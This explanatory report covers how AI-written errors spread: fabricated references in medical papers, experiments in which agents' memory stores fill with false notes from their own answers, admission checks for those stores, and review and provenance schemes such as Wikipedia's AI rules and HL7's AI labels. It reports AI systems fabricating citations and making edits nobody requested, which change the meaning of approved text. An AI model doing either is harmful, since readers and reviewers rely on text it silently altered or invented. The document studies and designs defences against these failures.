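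Researchers used an automated system to scan 2,471,758 papers from an open-access archive, dating from January 2023 to 18 February 2026, according to HealthDay's *audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026). The papers contained 125.6 million references. The researchers checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, a number that the main US index of medical literature assigns to each paper, and excluded the other 23%. They searched for the references' titles in PubMed and three other databases, and used AI to separate fabrications from harmless differences such as a shortened title. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, ThePrint reports.

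Over the whole period that is about one paper in 880, but the rate rose steeply. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives these figures:

| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

The share of affected papers grew about tenfold in roughly three years. The timing fits the spread of chatbots, but the study could not determine the cause, according to Practical Neurology. The study lists paper mills (businesses that sell fake studies), deliberate misconduct and careless use of AI as possible explanations. These can overlap, since paper mills can also use chatbots.

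The true number may well be higher. The team estimated how often a flagged reference was really fabricated, but not how many fabrications their system missed. They also excluded references without an identifier, which could have lowered the count considerably. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so a fabricated reference could enter the audit only if it carried one that belonged to something else. Many fabricated references presumably carry no identifier, and the team would not have checked them.

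Even at one in 277, few papers in the audit had a detected fabrication, so a reader who opens a paper at random will probably not find a fabricated reference. The low correction rate is more worrying. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the flagged papers remained in the literature uncorrected. These papers have passed peer review, the approval step in academic publishing. A researcher who copies a fabricated reference from one of them without looking up the cited study will add it to another bibliography.

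### How a false entry becomes evidence

AI researchers first saw this kind of feedback in model training. In 2024 Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that models degrade when trained on text that earlier models generated, an effect known as model collapse. Later work suggested that developers can avoid it by adding generated text to the real data instead of replacing the real data. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews this history but focuses on a faster loop that involves no training.

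Many AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks over many steps, save notes and search them later. Suppose an agent at the pump factory reads the manual, takes the figure from the wrong page and saves the note "Casing bolt torque: 65 Nm". When a mechanic asks about casing bolts next month, the system retrieves this note as it would a page of the manual. The model's input doesn't show that the note is unchecked unless someone recorded that with the note.

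The search program cannot be relied on to filter out the note. It ranks entries by how closely they match the question, and "65 Nm" matches a question about torque just as well as "45 Nm" does. Chen and colleagues tested three common ranking methods on true records and on copies with one digit changed. Two methods scored the true and false versions identically, and the third method's scores differed by at most 0.0052. They point out that the ranking cannot detect an error in the answer because the query contains only the question.

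Some systems decide which notes to keep, usually by how new or useful a note seems. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) shows why this doesn't filter out a false note such as "Alice graduated in 2015" when the original conversation gave 2012. The false note is as recent, as relevant and as new to the store as the true one would be.

### An admission check for agent memory

Zhang and Li propose a check on each fact before it enters the store. The program asks a language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the source text supports the fact. It asks K times and takes the average:

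support = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Zhang and Li recommend collecting five ratings of a fact and admitting it only if their average is at least 0.7. In this report's terms, this is a small automated review gate, although the same model may be both author and reviewer.

The tests deliberately offered the store equal numbers of true and false facts. If the agent saved everything, half of the entries were false, so the 50% is a test condition and doesn't measure how contaminated real stores are. MemContam is a synthetic test with 1,000 true and 1,000 false facts from short, clear texts. The two other tests, LoCoMo-Contam and MSC-Contam, use facts from collections of long human conversations, with one detail changed in each fact.

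The answer score (F1) in this table measures how closely the agent's answers match the correct ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The counts of admitted facts are calculated from the rates Zhang and Li report for their main model.

| Test | True facts admitted | False facts admitted | False share after the check | Answer score without the check | Answer score with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemContam | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% | 0.474 | 0.840 |
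| LoCoMo-Contam | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% | 0.227 | 0.230 |
| MSC-Contam | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% | 0.338 | 0.356 |

On the synthetic test, the check nearly doubled the answer score. Admitting facts at random did not help (0.443), so the gain did not come from storing fewer facts. But Zhang and Li call this result close to an upper limit, because the texts were unambiguous and the model that judged the facts belonged to the same family as the one that generated them.

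The check was much weaker on the conversation tests, which look more like ordinary use. On MSC-Contam it let through more than half of the false facts. On LoCoMo-Contam it rejected more of the false facts but also 21 of the 50 true ones, mostly because people in long conversations tend to imply facts or spread them over many turns. The best of the other models did better on that test, admitting 34 true facts and 8 false ones. A factory that lost a third of its correct maintenance notes might still reasonably prefer to save everything and check the notes by hand.

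The answer scores hardly changed in these two tests. Zhang and Li had already put the correct facts into the store, so the agent could find the right answer whatever the check admitted. The tests therefore don't show how much the check would improve answers from a store of real conversations.

The check also tests whether the source supports a fact, not whether the fact is true. If an agent takes 65 from the manual's page on the larger pump, and the program shows the checking model that same page, the page will support the figure even though it is for the wrong pump. Zhang and Li warn that users may treat a filtered store as verified when it has only passed a consistency test. That would repeat the problem with the skimmed procedure.

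### When an agent reads its own answers

Zhang and Li argue that false entries compound over a long task. Their longest test doesn't quite show this, because the facts came from the test set and the agent's answers never went back into the store. Without the check, the share of false entries stayed at 50% for 100 turns and the answer score levelled off at about 0.45.

Chen and colleagues fed a model's answers back into the records it was given. They invented a company with a single figure, such as 68.91 million, and a false version with one digit changed. The store began with ten records, of which either one or nine were false. At each step, the program drew eight records at random, simply asked the model for the figure, and added its answer to the store. The program repeated this 150 times and never deleted a record.

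If f is the false share of the store, n is the number of records and g(f) is the chance that the next answer is false, then each step changes the false share on average by about:

(g(f) − f) / n

So the share of false answers in the store should rise if the model's new answers are false more often than the stored ones, and slowly fall if they are false less often.

When nine out of ten records were false at the start, four of the five models leaned towards the truth on this measure, but most of their stores still filled up with false records. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with more than half of the store false, 39 ended mostly true, and only 8 finished between the two groups. Chen and colleagues say they cannot explain this split. The average false share was 79%, but only 18 runs ended within ten percentage points of it, so an average over many such stores would describe hardly any of them.

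Two runs of the same model had very different outcomes, although in both the first question came with eight records, seven of them false. In one run, the model answered with the true figure, went on to write the truth 148 times out of 150, and left a store that was 7% false. In the other, it answered with the false figure and repeated it 146 times, leaving a store that was 99.4% false. This was the highest share possible because the store still held the one true record from the start. Nobody had attacked either store or added anything to it from outside.

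When one model began with a single false record in ten, half of its 20 runs ended with the store captured, meaning more than half false. Larger models did not reliably do better. With nine false records in ten at the start, which a manager could fairly say no sensible factory would have, the store ended up captured in all 20 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's runs and 14 of GPT-4o's 20. The researchers had predicted that fewer than half of these runs would end that way. Both models are well behind today's best, and nobody has repeated the test on newer ones.

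A better reason to doubt that real stores behave this badly is that most real systems rank records by similarity instead of drawing them at random. When Chen and colleagues added a ranking method, the share of runs that ended mostly false fell from 53% to 3% among those that started with one false record in ten, and rose from 93% to 100% among those that started with nine in ten. The ranking kept returning the same records, so a store that started mostly correct or mostly false tended to stay that way. The comparison covered only two models with ten runs each, but it suggests that a mostly correct store is safer than the main experiment implies, and that a mostly false one has almost no chance of recovering by itself.

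The invented company is also a hard case, because no model could already know its figure. In a second experiment, on the capitals of 36 real places, the models repeated a unanimous falsehood 71% of the time for the facts they knew least well and 41% of the time for those they knew best. Models probably know the casing torque of one pump model much less well than they know a capital like Paris.

### Where the two studies disagree

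Chen and colleagues also tried an admission check that accepted an answer only if it agreed with the majority of the records the search had just returned. When most records in the store were true at the start, the check helped or made no difference in all five models. When most were false, it accepted the falsehood and rejected the correction. In a further test with three models, the stores averaged between 73% and 93% false without the check, and all three averaged over 99% false with it.

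Chen and colleagues present this as a limit on the approach that Zhang and Li recommend. It is one, but it is narrower than it first appears. Zhang and Li's check tests whether a source supports a fact, while the majority check tests whether the fact agrees with the agent's earlier notes. A correct value of 45, read from the right page of the manual, should pass Zhang and Li's check even if the store holds a hundred notes containing 65. Chen and colleagues accept that a failure of their simple check doesn't show that a stronger one would fail.

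The difference shrinks in the conversation tests, however. Zhang and Li put the correct facts into the store before their program searched it for supporting material, so the check compared new claims with earlier notes that included the right answers. This is close to the condition in which the majority check did well. They did not test what happens when the notes are mostly wrong. It seems fairly clear that, for safety, an organisation's automated check should compare a new entry with the manual or another controlled source rather than with the assistant's earlier output.

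The two papers also interpret a falling answer score differently. Zhang and Li treat it as damage from false premises, while Chen and colleagues found that the correct answer could often still be recovered. When at least half of a store was false, the correct figure was on average 38 percentage points more likely to appear in at least one of eight separate attempts than in a single attempt. They conclude that the store had lost consistency rather than information. This finding is more useful to an engineer repairing the store than to a mechanic who will ask once and act on the answer.

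Labelling records by origin did not reliably help either. Chen and colleagues expected such labels to reduce contamination in stores where most records were false, but they did so in only two of five models. In one model, the chance of writing a false answer fell from 80% to 22%, while in another it rose from 31% to 58%. The labels had a consistent effect only when they were correlated with the truth. The label "Written by the assistant" gives a model little evidence about whether the torque is right. A label showing that someone has compared the record with the manual is more useful, and an organisation can also restrict the assistant's searches to records checked in this way.

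Correct entries helped more when they came early. Chen and colleagues added 15 true records to mostly false stores over the 150 steps. When all 15 came first, 20% of the runs still ended mostly false, compared with 33% when they spread the records evenly, 40% when they left them until last, and 47% when they added none. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the schedules ranked in the same order in later tests with 220 runs each. In another small test, adding 45 true records at the end worked no better than adding none. The factory would therefore do better to check its procedures before loading them into the assistant than to wait for mechanics to report wrong answers. By then, the assistant may have written 65 into its notes a few dozen times.

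## The stages from draft to source of truth

A drug factory that checks its procedures before loading them into an AI assistant still needs a way for both the assistant's search program and the mechanics to tell the checked procedures from the rest. Organisations handle this by recording the stage each item has reached, called its review status, and limiting who may change it.

### States and permitted moves

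An item starts as an unreviewed draft. It goes under review when somebody submits it, and is approved if the approver is satisfied. Approval and publication are separate steps because a factory might approve a new pump procedure but keep the old one in force until every shift has been briefed. The new procedure becomes the source of truth when the factory publishes it as the current version. It is superseded when a newer version replaces it, or withdrawn when the factory decides nobody should use it.

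The moves below are strict enough for a pump procedure, and would be too strict for most help-desk notes.

| Move | Who may make it | What must be true first | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or edited text → unreviewed draft | Anyone, including an AI system | Nothing | Who or what wrote it, and when |
| Unreviewed draft → under review | The person responsible for the draft | That person has checked it against its sources | The exact version submitted |
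| Under review → returned as a draft, or rejected | Approver, on the reviewer's advice | The text has a fault, or the factory has no use for it | The reasons, step by step |
| Under review → approved | Approver, who did not write the item | A reviewer has checked this version, and no fault remains open | Approver's name, date, version and scope |
| Approved → published | Document controller | Staff know about the change | Start date and location |
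| Published → superseded | Document controller, while publishing the replacement | An approved replacement exists | A link to the replacement |
| Published → withdrawn | Approver or duty engineer | Someone has good reason to think the item is wrong or unsafe | The reason, the time and who received a warning |

The software should refuse any move that isn't in the table, so a draft can't go straight to publication because a job is urgent.

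Withdrawing a procedure requires much less than approving one. One engineer with a reasonable suspicion can do it, because a mistaken withdrawal delays a repair by an afternoon, while a wrong procedure left in force can damage more pumps. The balance is different for emergency procedures, where having no instructions may be worse than having imperfect ones.

### One approval for one exact text

Approval applies only to the text that the approver saw. Software can enforce this with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Changing a single number in the file, such as 45 to 65, produces a different code. The publishing program can compare the file's code with the one in the approval record and block publication if they differ.

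Any later edit by a person or an AI system, even a corrected comma, creates a new draft that goes back through review. The published version stays in force in the meantime. Software can reduce the work by showing the reviewer only what changed, but the reviewer still has to consider what else depends on the change. For example, if an engineer replaces the gasket in step 9 with a softer one, the torque in step 11 may now be too high, even though nobody edited that step.

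AI editing makes it riskier to exempt small changes from review. The English Wikipedia lets its editors use language models for basic copyedits to their own writing, but warns that a model can go beyond the request and change the meaning, so that the cited sources no longer support the text (quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). Someone who asks an AI system to tidy the wording of an approved procedure may not notice that it has also changed a number. Any edit should therefore return the document to draft automatically, without anyone having to judge whether the edit was minor.

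### Keeping authors and approvers apart

The system that wrote an item can't approve it. A second pass by the same model may repeat any misreading from the first, and the model can't be held accountable for the result. The rule also applies to a manager who requested the draft and took on the author's role, since they would be approving their own work.

*Implementing Human-in-the-Loop AI Review in Drupal Content Moderation* (Khader, 2026) describes how to enforce this in Drupal, a program for running websites. The AI system writes a draft and moves it to a state called "Needs review", where a person accepts, edits or rejects it. The AI is subject to the same permissions as any other user, so it can't publish unless someone has given it that right. Khader works for a firm that builds Drupal sites and reports no test of the arrangement, but the principle seems sound. The arrangement would fail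 if an AI agent worked through the manager's account, because the software would give the agent the manager's permissions. The agent therefore needs its own account, without the right to approve anything.

A rejection should come with reasons. "Step 11 gives the figure for the larger pump" lets the author fix the fault, whereas "not acceptable" may just prompt the model to produce another plausible number. The same fault can also recur in the next procedure, so Khader argues that teams should add the reasons to the guidelines the AI receives before it writes. He says teams that do this have less to review over time, but gives no figures. For the pump, the new guideline might be "Take torque values only from the page for the exact model number". The model may not always follow it, so reviewers would still have to check the torque.

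### What different schemes accept as enough

Schemes with fairly similar states can require very different things before an item moves up.

| Scheme | States | What is enough for promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Construction projects (ISO 19650) | Work in progress, shared, published, archive | The producing team's own check before sharing, then authorisation before publication |
| Support teams (Knowledge-Centered Service) | Work in progress, not validated, validated, archived | One trained user's confidence in the answer, and compliance with the house format |
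| Wikipedia's draft review | Submitted, under review, accepted or declined | Acceptance by one qualified volunteer |
| Audit of German health insurers' websites | Model finding, record checked by code, case decided by a person | A documented human decision, after checks on the quote, its context, official sources and counterarguments |

ISO 19650 is a set of international standards for managing information about buildings and other built assets. Architects, engineers and contractors exchange files through a common data environment, which the reference entry *ISO 19650* describes as the agreed source of information for a project. As practitioners usually explain the standards, other teams can coordinate their work with a file once it is shared, and people can build from it once it is published. For example, an electrical engineer needs the structural drawings to plan cable routes long before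 anyone should pour concrete from them. The pump factory's table has no equivalent of this "shared" state. UK BIM Framework (2022), the British guidance on the standards, has separate sections on controlling revisions to work in progress, shared and published information.

A shared state could also suit AI output. The planner at the drug factory could use the draft pump procedure to estimate how long the job will take, but the mechanics could not yet work from it. This is safe only if the mechanics can't easily open the shared copy, or if its status is hard to miss when they do.

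### When reuse counts as review

Support teams record their answers to customers' questions in short articles for colleagues to reuse. Many follow a method from the Consortium for Service Innovation, a non-profit association. The method was called Knowledge-Centered Service until the Consortium's latest guide, *Knowledge-Centered Success* (2027), changed the name. The Consortium's *KCS Glossary* describes knowledge as never 100% complete or accurate, and the method uses relatively little formal approval.

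The Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2* defines the article states. A "work in progress" article has no answer yet. A "not validated" article has an answer, but the team lacks confidence in it or the article doesn't follow the house format. It becomes "validated" when a trained user works on it, is confident in the answer and finds that the article follows the format. That confidence can come from a customer's confirmation, reproducing the problem, or experience alone. A trained author can therefore validate their own article, which the pump factory's table forbids. Trainees can write only "not validated" articles, which a coach then reviews.

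Staff can see articles that nobody has validated, and the Consortium advises them to use their judgement. It opposes checking every such article because many will never be reused, so the effort would be wasted. It also argues that articles should be released quickly. By its own figures, the value of a support article starts to fall 30 days after someone first discovers the issue, while many organisations take 60 to 90 days or more to release one.

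These arguments hold for a help desk, where a customer with a broken printer soon finds out whether the advice worked. The mechanic who tightens a bolt to 65 newton metres can't tell at the time whether that figure is right, because the leak appears weeks later. If the procedure is wrong, using it ten times would still make it look well tested. Reuse can replace review only when users find out quickly that an answer is wrong and can easily report it.

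The latest guide also requires slightly less evidence. Under the previous edition of the Consortium for Service Innovation's *Technique 5.2*, a trained user who reused an article needed the customer's confirmation that it had solved the problem before validating it. The current edition requires only the user's own confidence. The Consortium's *What's New in Knowledge-Centered Success?* does not mention this change, though it cites new AI and automation tools as a reason for updating the method.

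Some organisations go further and publish articles on a timer. Five days after staff reuse an article for the third time, it becomes visible to customers "whether or not it is Validated", unless somebody stops it. This is level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The Consortium recommends it only as a temporary measure for teams still learning the method. AI assistants would weaken this check further if the software counted their retrievals as reuse, because three automated searches could then start the timer before any person had read the article.

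The method does have a stricter track for articles about policy, regulation or law, which only designated people may create or change. The University of Maryland applies this by reviewing an article only if it is on the strict track and its author is outside the group that owns the subject. The pump procedure would belong on that track.

### Wikipedia's draft review and its ban on AI text

New writers on the English Wikipedia often submit drafts through the Articles for creation process. *WikiProject Articles for creation/Reviewing instructions* restricts reviewing to volunteers who meet set criteria. A helper program lets them mark a draft as under review, accept it, decline it, or comment without changing its status, and it notifies the author of the outcome. Reviewers take full responsibility for every action they take with it.

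Other people can still edit a Wikipedia article after it is accepted, and on most pages their changes go live at once. Wikipedia relies on readers and other editors to notice bad changes, which works better on pages with many visitors than on those with few. A factory that issued procedures this way would have to search the edit history to find out which text a mechanic had worked from.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a stricter rule on AI text, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Adair (2026) reports that more than 40 editors joined the discussion and that support was overwhelming (*Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). The earlier guideline banned only new articles written from scratch by AI. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now bars editors from using them to generate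 or rewrite article content, except to copyedit their own work or translate articles from other Wikipedias. Outside those exceptions, AI text is no longer acceptable even after careful human review.

Wikipedia therefore decides an item's standing by its origin. Its stated reason is that AI text often breaks the site's core content policies, and one editor told 404 Media that problems with such text were overwhelming volunteers. An organisation with few reviewers and unlimited submissions may reasonably reject a whole class of drafts because checking each one takes too much time. The drug factory has fewer drafts, paid staff to review them, and the right manual available.

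The rule is also hard to enforce by origin alone, because some people naturally write like a language model. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* explains that editors should therefore not reject text merely for its style. They should check whether it complies with the content policies and look at the author's recent edits.

Wikify's *Why we're pulling back the curtain on AfC*, a newsletter's analysis of its own sample of drafts, found that AI use was the third most common reason for declining a draft, after doubts about whether the subject merited an article and a lack of reliable sources. Reviewers had raised concerns about AI in 16% of the drafts, counting feedback on earlier submissions. Reviewers later approved thirteen of the drafts flagged for AI. Their authors may have rewritten them, or the reviewers who flagged them may have been wrong about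 the AI, and the count doesn't separate the two.

### A review state is not a finding

*LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (Möller, 2026) describes an audit that used AI to review content rather than write it. The audit covered 56,198 public pages from 84 websites and sub-sites. Fixed rules and a cheap AI screening sent 18,215 pages to a more thorough AI review and gave the other 37,983 a lower priority. The thorough review produced 35,998 records, each describing a passage that might be medically wrong, legally incomplete, out of date or otherwise in need of attention.

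A program then checked whether each quoted passage appeared on the page and found 31,347 of them, about 87%. It checked only that the words were there, so a passage it found can still come from a correct page. Möller treats the records as candidate evidence. Before anyone makes a public claim about an insurer, a person has to check the passage in context, compare it with official sources where relevant, consider the counterarguments and document a decision.

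The audit's "lower priority" label would be easy to misread as a pass. Möller had another AI model look at 300 lower-priority pages, chosen partly because they seemed more likely to have problems. The model flagged 100 of them, 42 as serious candidates for review. Because the sample was deliberately skewed and no person checked the flags, these figures don't show how common problems are across all lower-priority pages. They are still reason enough not to show readers a green tick on the remaining pages.

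Agreement between models did not settle cases either. Two models sorted 182 flagged cases into three groups: keep for review, check the sources, or low value. They agreed on 75.8%, when chance alone would have produced 48.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.53 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means full agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

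Möller warns that two models can make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. A model and a web page can also give the same outdated account of the law. A third model later re-examined the eight cases that one of the two models had kept for review. It kept five, left two pending and classified one as a false positive, but it came from the same company as the model whose cases it was checking.

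The workflow sent 21,452 records for case review. At an assumed ten minutes each, that would take one person about two years of full-time work. Möller reports no cases that a person has decided, so the audit doesn't provide a count of errors. Its strict final step prevents false public accusations, but it can't correct any page until someone reviews the cases.

### After approval

An approved item can become wrong without anyone editing it, for instance when the manufacturer revises the pump's manual. The approver can set a review date, but the organisation has to decide what happens if that date passes without a review. Automatic expiry stops people from using an old procedure, but it can leave the night shift with no procedure because the reviewer is on holiday. Leaving the item in force with an overdue notice avoids that, but people get used to such notices and ignore them. For the pump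 procedure, a month's grace followed by expiry might be a fair compromise.

Some events should trigger a review before the date:

- The manufacturer issues a new manual or changes a part.
- A rule that the procedure depends on changes.
- A pump fails, or a mechanic reports a problem.
- Someone finds a serious error in another document from the same AI system.

Möller's audit suggests that old content is a common concern. The models flagged possibly outdated passages on 42 of the 84 websites, but such candidate evidence is weak. A separate, mostly automated search of the same sites found only four with a clear public statement of how often staff update the content, and only six with a clear way to report mistakes. Insurers may have internal procedures that they don't publish, but a reader who spots an old benefit rule still needs somewhere to report it.

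A correction is an edit, so it creates a new draft and goes through the review gate. The old version can remain in force during a small correction unless it could hurt someone. The Consortium for Service Innovation generally keeps a published article visible after someone flags it, and tells staff to escalate immediately if it might harm customers. It also advises organisations to archive articles instead of deleting them, so links from old cases still work, and suggests keeping a copy of the article exactly as a customer received it. In a recall, that copy shows who got the wrong text.

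Withdrawing the original doesn't change anything that people have already copied from it. If each document records which others it drew on, a program can follow those links:

```
withdraw(item):
    mark item "withdrawn" and take it out of search
    recall(item)

recall(item):
    warn everyone who received item
    for each document that drew on item:
        if the document is not already suspended:
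            suspend it and ask its owner to check it
            recall(document)
```

Suspension is temporary. The recall will suspend some harmless documents, such as a slide that used only step 3, and their owners can lift the suspension after a quick look. It will miss retyped or printed copies because no link leads to them, so the organisation has to search for the faulty text and ask people whether they have copies.

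### The pump procedure from first draft to recall

In the invented pump example, the AI system writes version 1, an unreviewed draft, on 2 March, with 65 newton metres in step 11. The maintenance manager adds the local name of a valve, which creates version 2, then ticks a box to confirm the check against the manual and submits it. The manager has read the steps but not compared the figures. Software can require the tick but can't detect whether the manager opened the manual.

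On 5 March the approver returns version 2 on the reviewer's advice, because step 3 leaves out the number of the site's power-isolation form. The AI system adds the number, producing version 3. A comparison of the two versions shows that it has also reworded step 9, which nobody requested. The reviewer checks steps 3 and 9 carefully but only skims step 11, which has been wrong since version 1 and doesn't appear in the comparison because it hasn't changed. Reviewing just the changes is safe only if somebody has already checked the rest properly.

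The approver signs version 3 on 10 March, approving it for seal replacement on this pump model at this site. The factory publishes it on 16 March, once every shift has had a briefing, and it supersedes the old procedure.

A mechanic uses version 3 in April. The pump leaks in May, so the mechanic fits a new gasket and follows step 11 again, tightening the bolts to 65. When the pump leaks again in September, an engineer opens the manual and finds that the figure should be 45. The duty engineer withdraws version 3 that afternoon.

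The old procedure does not automatically take effect again, because it may give the right torque but describe a seal that the factory no longer stocks. If a pump can't wait, an engineer can write an instruction for that one job and have the approver sign it. Meanwhile, version 4 changes the figure from 65 to 45. A different reviewer checks every figure in it against the manual, since the first review clearly wasn't thorough. Two days later the approver signs version 4 and the factory publishes it with a note explaining the change.

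During the recall, the factory finds the trainer's slide through its link to version 3. The trainer corrects it and writes to everyone who attended the course, as some of them may remember the figure as 65. The engineer at the other site had retyped the procedure, so that copy has no link and turns up only in a search for "casing bolts". The factory removes version 3 from the AI assistant's search and deletes the assistant's notes that contain the wrong figure. Adding a correct note would probably not be enough, because late corrections helped little in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

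The factory still has to check the pumps. Each work order records the version the mechanic used, so the factory can see that version 3 was used on three pumps. Mechanics inspect the bolts and gaskets on all three, including the two that haven't leaked yet.

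## How origin and review status are recorded

The factory could recall version 3 of the pump procedure because its records showed where the text had come from and which stage each version had reached. Many organisations use a single tag, "AI-generated", to record both. The tag is easy to add, but it doesn't show whether anyone may rely on the item.

### Two fields instead of one tag

The origin of a version never changes, while its review status can change several times. An AI system wrote most of version 4 of the pump procedure, and that is still true after the approver signs it. If a single tag records both origin and status and the approver removes it on approval, the factory can't find the document later when it discovers that this AI system often misreads manuals. Leaving the tag on makes approved procedures look like raw drafts, and mechanics will soon learn to ignore the tag.

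| Item at the pump factory | Origin | Review status | "AI-generated" tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 of the seal procedure | AI system | Unreviewed | Yes |
| Version 4, now in force | AI system, edited by people | Published | Yes |
| An engineer's first notes on another pump | Person | Unreviewed | No |
| A cleaning procedure from 2019, still in force | Person | Published | No |

A mechanic who avoided tagged documents would skip a checked procedure and might work from the engineer's notes.

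Keeping origin and review status in separate fields prevents a change to one from overwriting the other. An empty origin field should mean that nobody knows who or what wrote the item, and an empty status field should mean that it is unreviewed.

Code lists sometimes mix origin and review status. cognovis' *German Practice Management FHIR Profiles (R4)* (2026), a set of data formats for doctors' practices, has one list with four codes: AI-generated, AI-assisted, human-reviewed and human-approved. The list works if a record can hold two codes at once. If it can hold only one, "human-approved" replaces "AI-generated", and a later reader can't tell whether AI wrote the entry or only helped. The list also has no code for an entry that a person wrote and nobody has reviewed.

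Researchers who design shared stores of knowledge for AI agents have arrived at a similar separation. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI*, propose that each unit of knowledge should have five parts:

κ = (c, f, C, π, ρ)

In the pump example, c is the content ("tighten the casing bolts to 45 newton metres") and f is its form, here plain text. C is the set of conditions under which the content holds, such as this pump model with this gasket. The provenance, π, includes the manual page and the model that read it. The status, ρ, covers confidence, evidence of validation, version, and whether the unit is observed, inferred or hypothetical.

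The conditions serve much the same purpose as the scope of an approval. A store that merged notes on two pumps and dropped the model numbers could easily produce the original error in step 11. Gao and colleagues accept that the fields can become wrong when somebody merges or revises units. Their format is a proposal rather than a tested system, and an organisation would still need to add the approver's decision, which a confidence score can't replace.

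### The AI label in health records

HL7 writes standards for exchanging health data. Its FHIR format divides a patient's record into small items called resources, such as one lab result, one allergy or one care plan. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR* is a guide to marking the resources that AI has produced or changed.

The basic mark is a code, AIAST, short for "Artificial Intelligence asserted". Software puts it in a field called meta.security at the top of the item. It goes in a security field because HL7 counts integrity as part of security, and integrity includes the reliability and origin of data. Every kind of item has this field in the same position, so a program can find the label without first identifying the item's type, such as an allergy or a care plan.

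The AIAST code means only that AI had some influence on the item. HL7 states that the code doesn't indicate how much the AI did, or whether a clinician was involved or reviewed the result. A lab value that a model extracted from a PDF has the same label whether or not a doctor has compared it with the PDF.

Software can also label a single element. In HL7's example, a diagnostic report has the AIAST code on its coded conclusion, a bloodstream infection with *Staphylococcus aureus*. A second code at the top of the report, PROCESSINLINE, indicates that there are labels further down. The report as a whole also has the AIAST code, so a program that reads only the top can still detect that AI was involved somewhere.

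In an older HL7 build, the AIAST label on a whole item meant that AI had produced all of it, whereas in the current build it means that AI produced or changed at least some part. Datasets that combine records from both periods will therefore use the same label with two different meanings.

A missing label is weak evidence that a person wrote the item. HL7's guide does not cover detecting AI, and the labels are declarations by the system that produced the data. An item may lack a label because no AI was involved, or because the software that made it has never followed the guide.

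### Recording who checked an item

The guide puts any details beyond the label in a separate Provenance record. The record can name the AI system, its input, its instructions and the people who oversaw it. It can also link to a model card, which describes who made the model and how they trained it.

Suppose an AI system at the clinic finds a penicillin allergy in a referral letter and proposes adding it to the patient's record, and a doctor checks the letter and agrees. This invented and simplified record uses the guide's field names:

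```
AllergyIntolerance/penicillin-1
  code            penicillin
  meta.security   AIAST                             <- origin: AI was involved

Provenance/record-7
  target          AllergyIntolerance/penicillin-1   <- the item it describes
  recorded        3 November 2026, 10:15
  reason          AIAST
  agent           author: Device/extractor-2.1      <- the AI system
  agent           verifier: Practitioner/dr-shah    <- review: who checked it
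  entity          source: the referral letter       <- what the AI read
  entity          derivation: the prompt            <- what the AI had to do
```

Only the verifier line records the review. Without the Provenance record, another hospital would receive the allergy and the AIAST code but could not tell that Dr Shah had looked at the letter.

This fuller record still has gaps. A FHIR reference can specify a particular version of an item, but the references in HL7's own sample don't. If the clinic copies that pattern and somebody edits the allergy next week, Dr Shah's check will appear to cover the edit. The sample also records a single time for both the AI's work and the human check, which may have happened days apart. Two Provenance records, one for each act, would solve that. The word "verifier" also doesn't show whether the doctor read the whole letter or only the line the software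 highlighted.

HL7's examples have also varied in the role they give the person. In an early build, the person is the author and the AI is an "informant". Later guidance suggested listing the human checker as another author, while the full samples use "verifier". A program that looks only for verifiers would miss reviews recorded in the other two ways, so organisations that exchange data should agree on one role for the reviewer.

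The ballot version of the guide had a shorter way to show review. It defined three extra codes:

- AIRPT: an AI system reported the content.
- CLINAST_AIRPT: a clinician reviewed and asserted content that an AI system had reported.
- AIAST_CLINRPT: an AI system asserted the content, based on what a clinician had reported.

HL7's change log since the ballot lists the removal of AIRPT and of "experimental provenance codes", which seems to cover all three. CLINAST_AIRPT would have let a receiving program determine from the label alone that a clinician had reviewed an item. It combined origin and review in one value, so somebody would have had to replace it whenever the item changed, but nothing as simple has taken its place.

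The same change log makes the AIAST label compulsory, while Provenance remains optional. HL7 therefore warns that programs should not treat missing Provenance as a sign that AI was not involved. A hospital that receives an AI-labelled allergy record without Provenance would be wise to assume that nobody has reviewed it, although the missing Provenance doesn't show this.

Provenance records also make a recall possible. *Healthcare AI Transparency ballot* (2025), a post by John Moehrke, one of the guide's authors, gives the example of a model or prompt that turns out to produce unsafe recommendations. Searching for AIAST would return everything that any AI system had touched, so to find one model's output, the hospital needs the Provenance records that name that model. US software rules will help less with this. A rule published on 28 October 2026 removes the requirement for certified health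 software to disclose certain details ("source attributes") about its decision-support tools, according to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026). Those details concern the tool rather than any one record, but a hospital could have used them to describe the model.

The guide has been revised since its ballot, but was still changing late in 2026. In August, comments from the ballot, in which HL7's members vote on a draft, were under review. A later build by Schifman, Moehrke and colleagues is numbered 1.0.0 and labelled "STU 1", meaning a standard for trial use. It relies on a software package dated 28 October 2026, and still has a notice that it isn't an authorised publication. Developers can reasonably build on the AIAST label, but the details of Provenance will probably change.

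### A trial in two German practices

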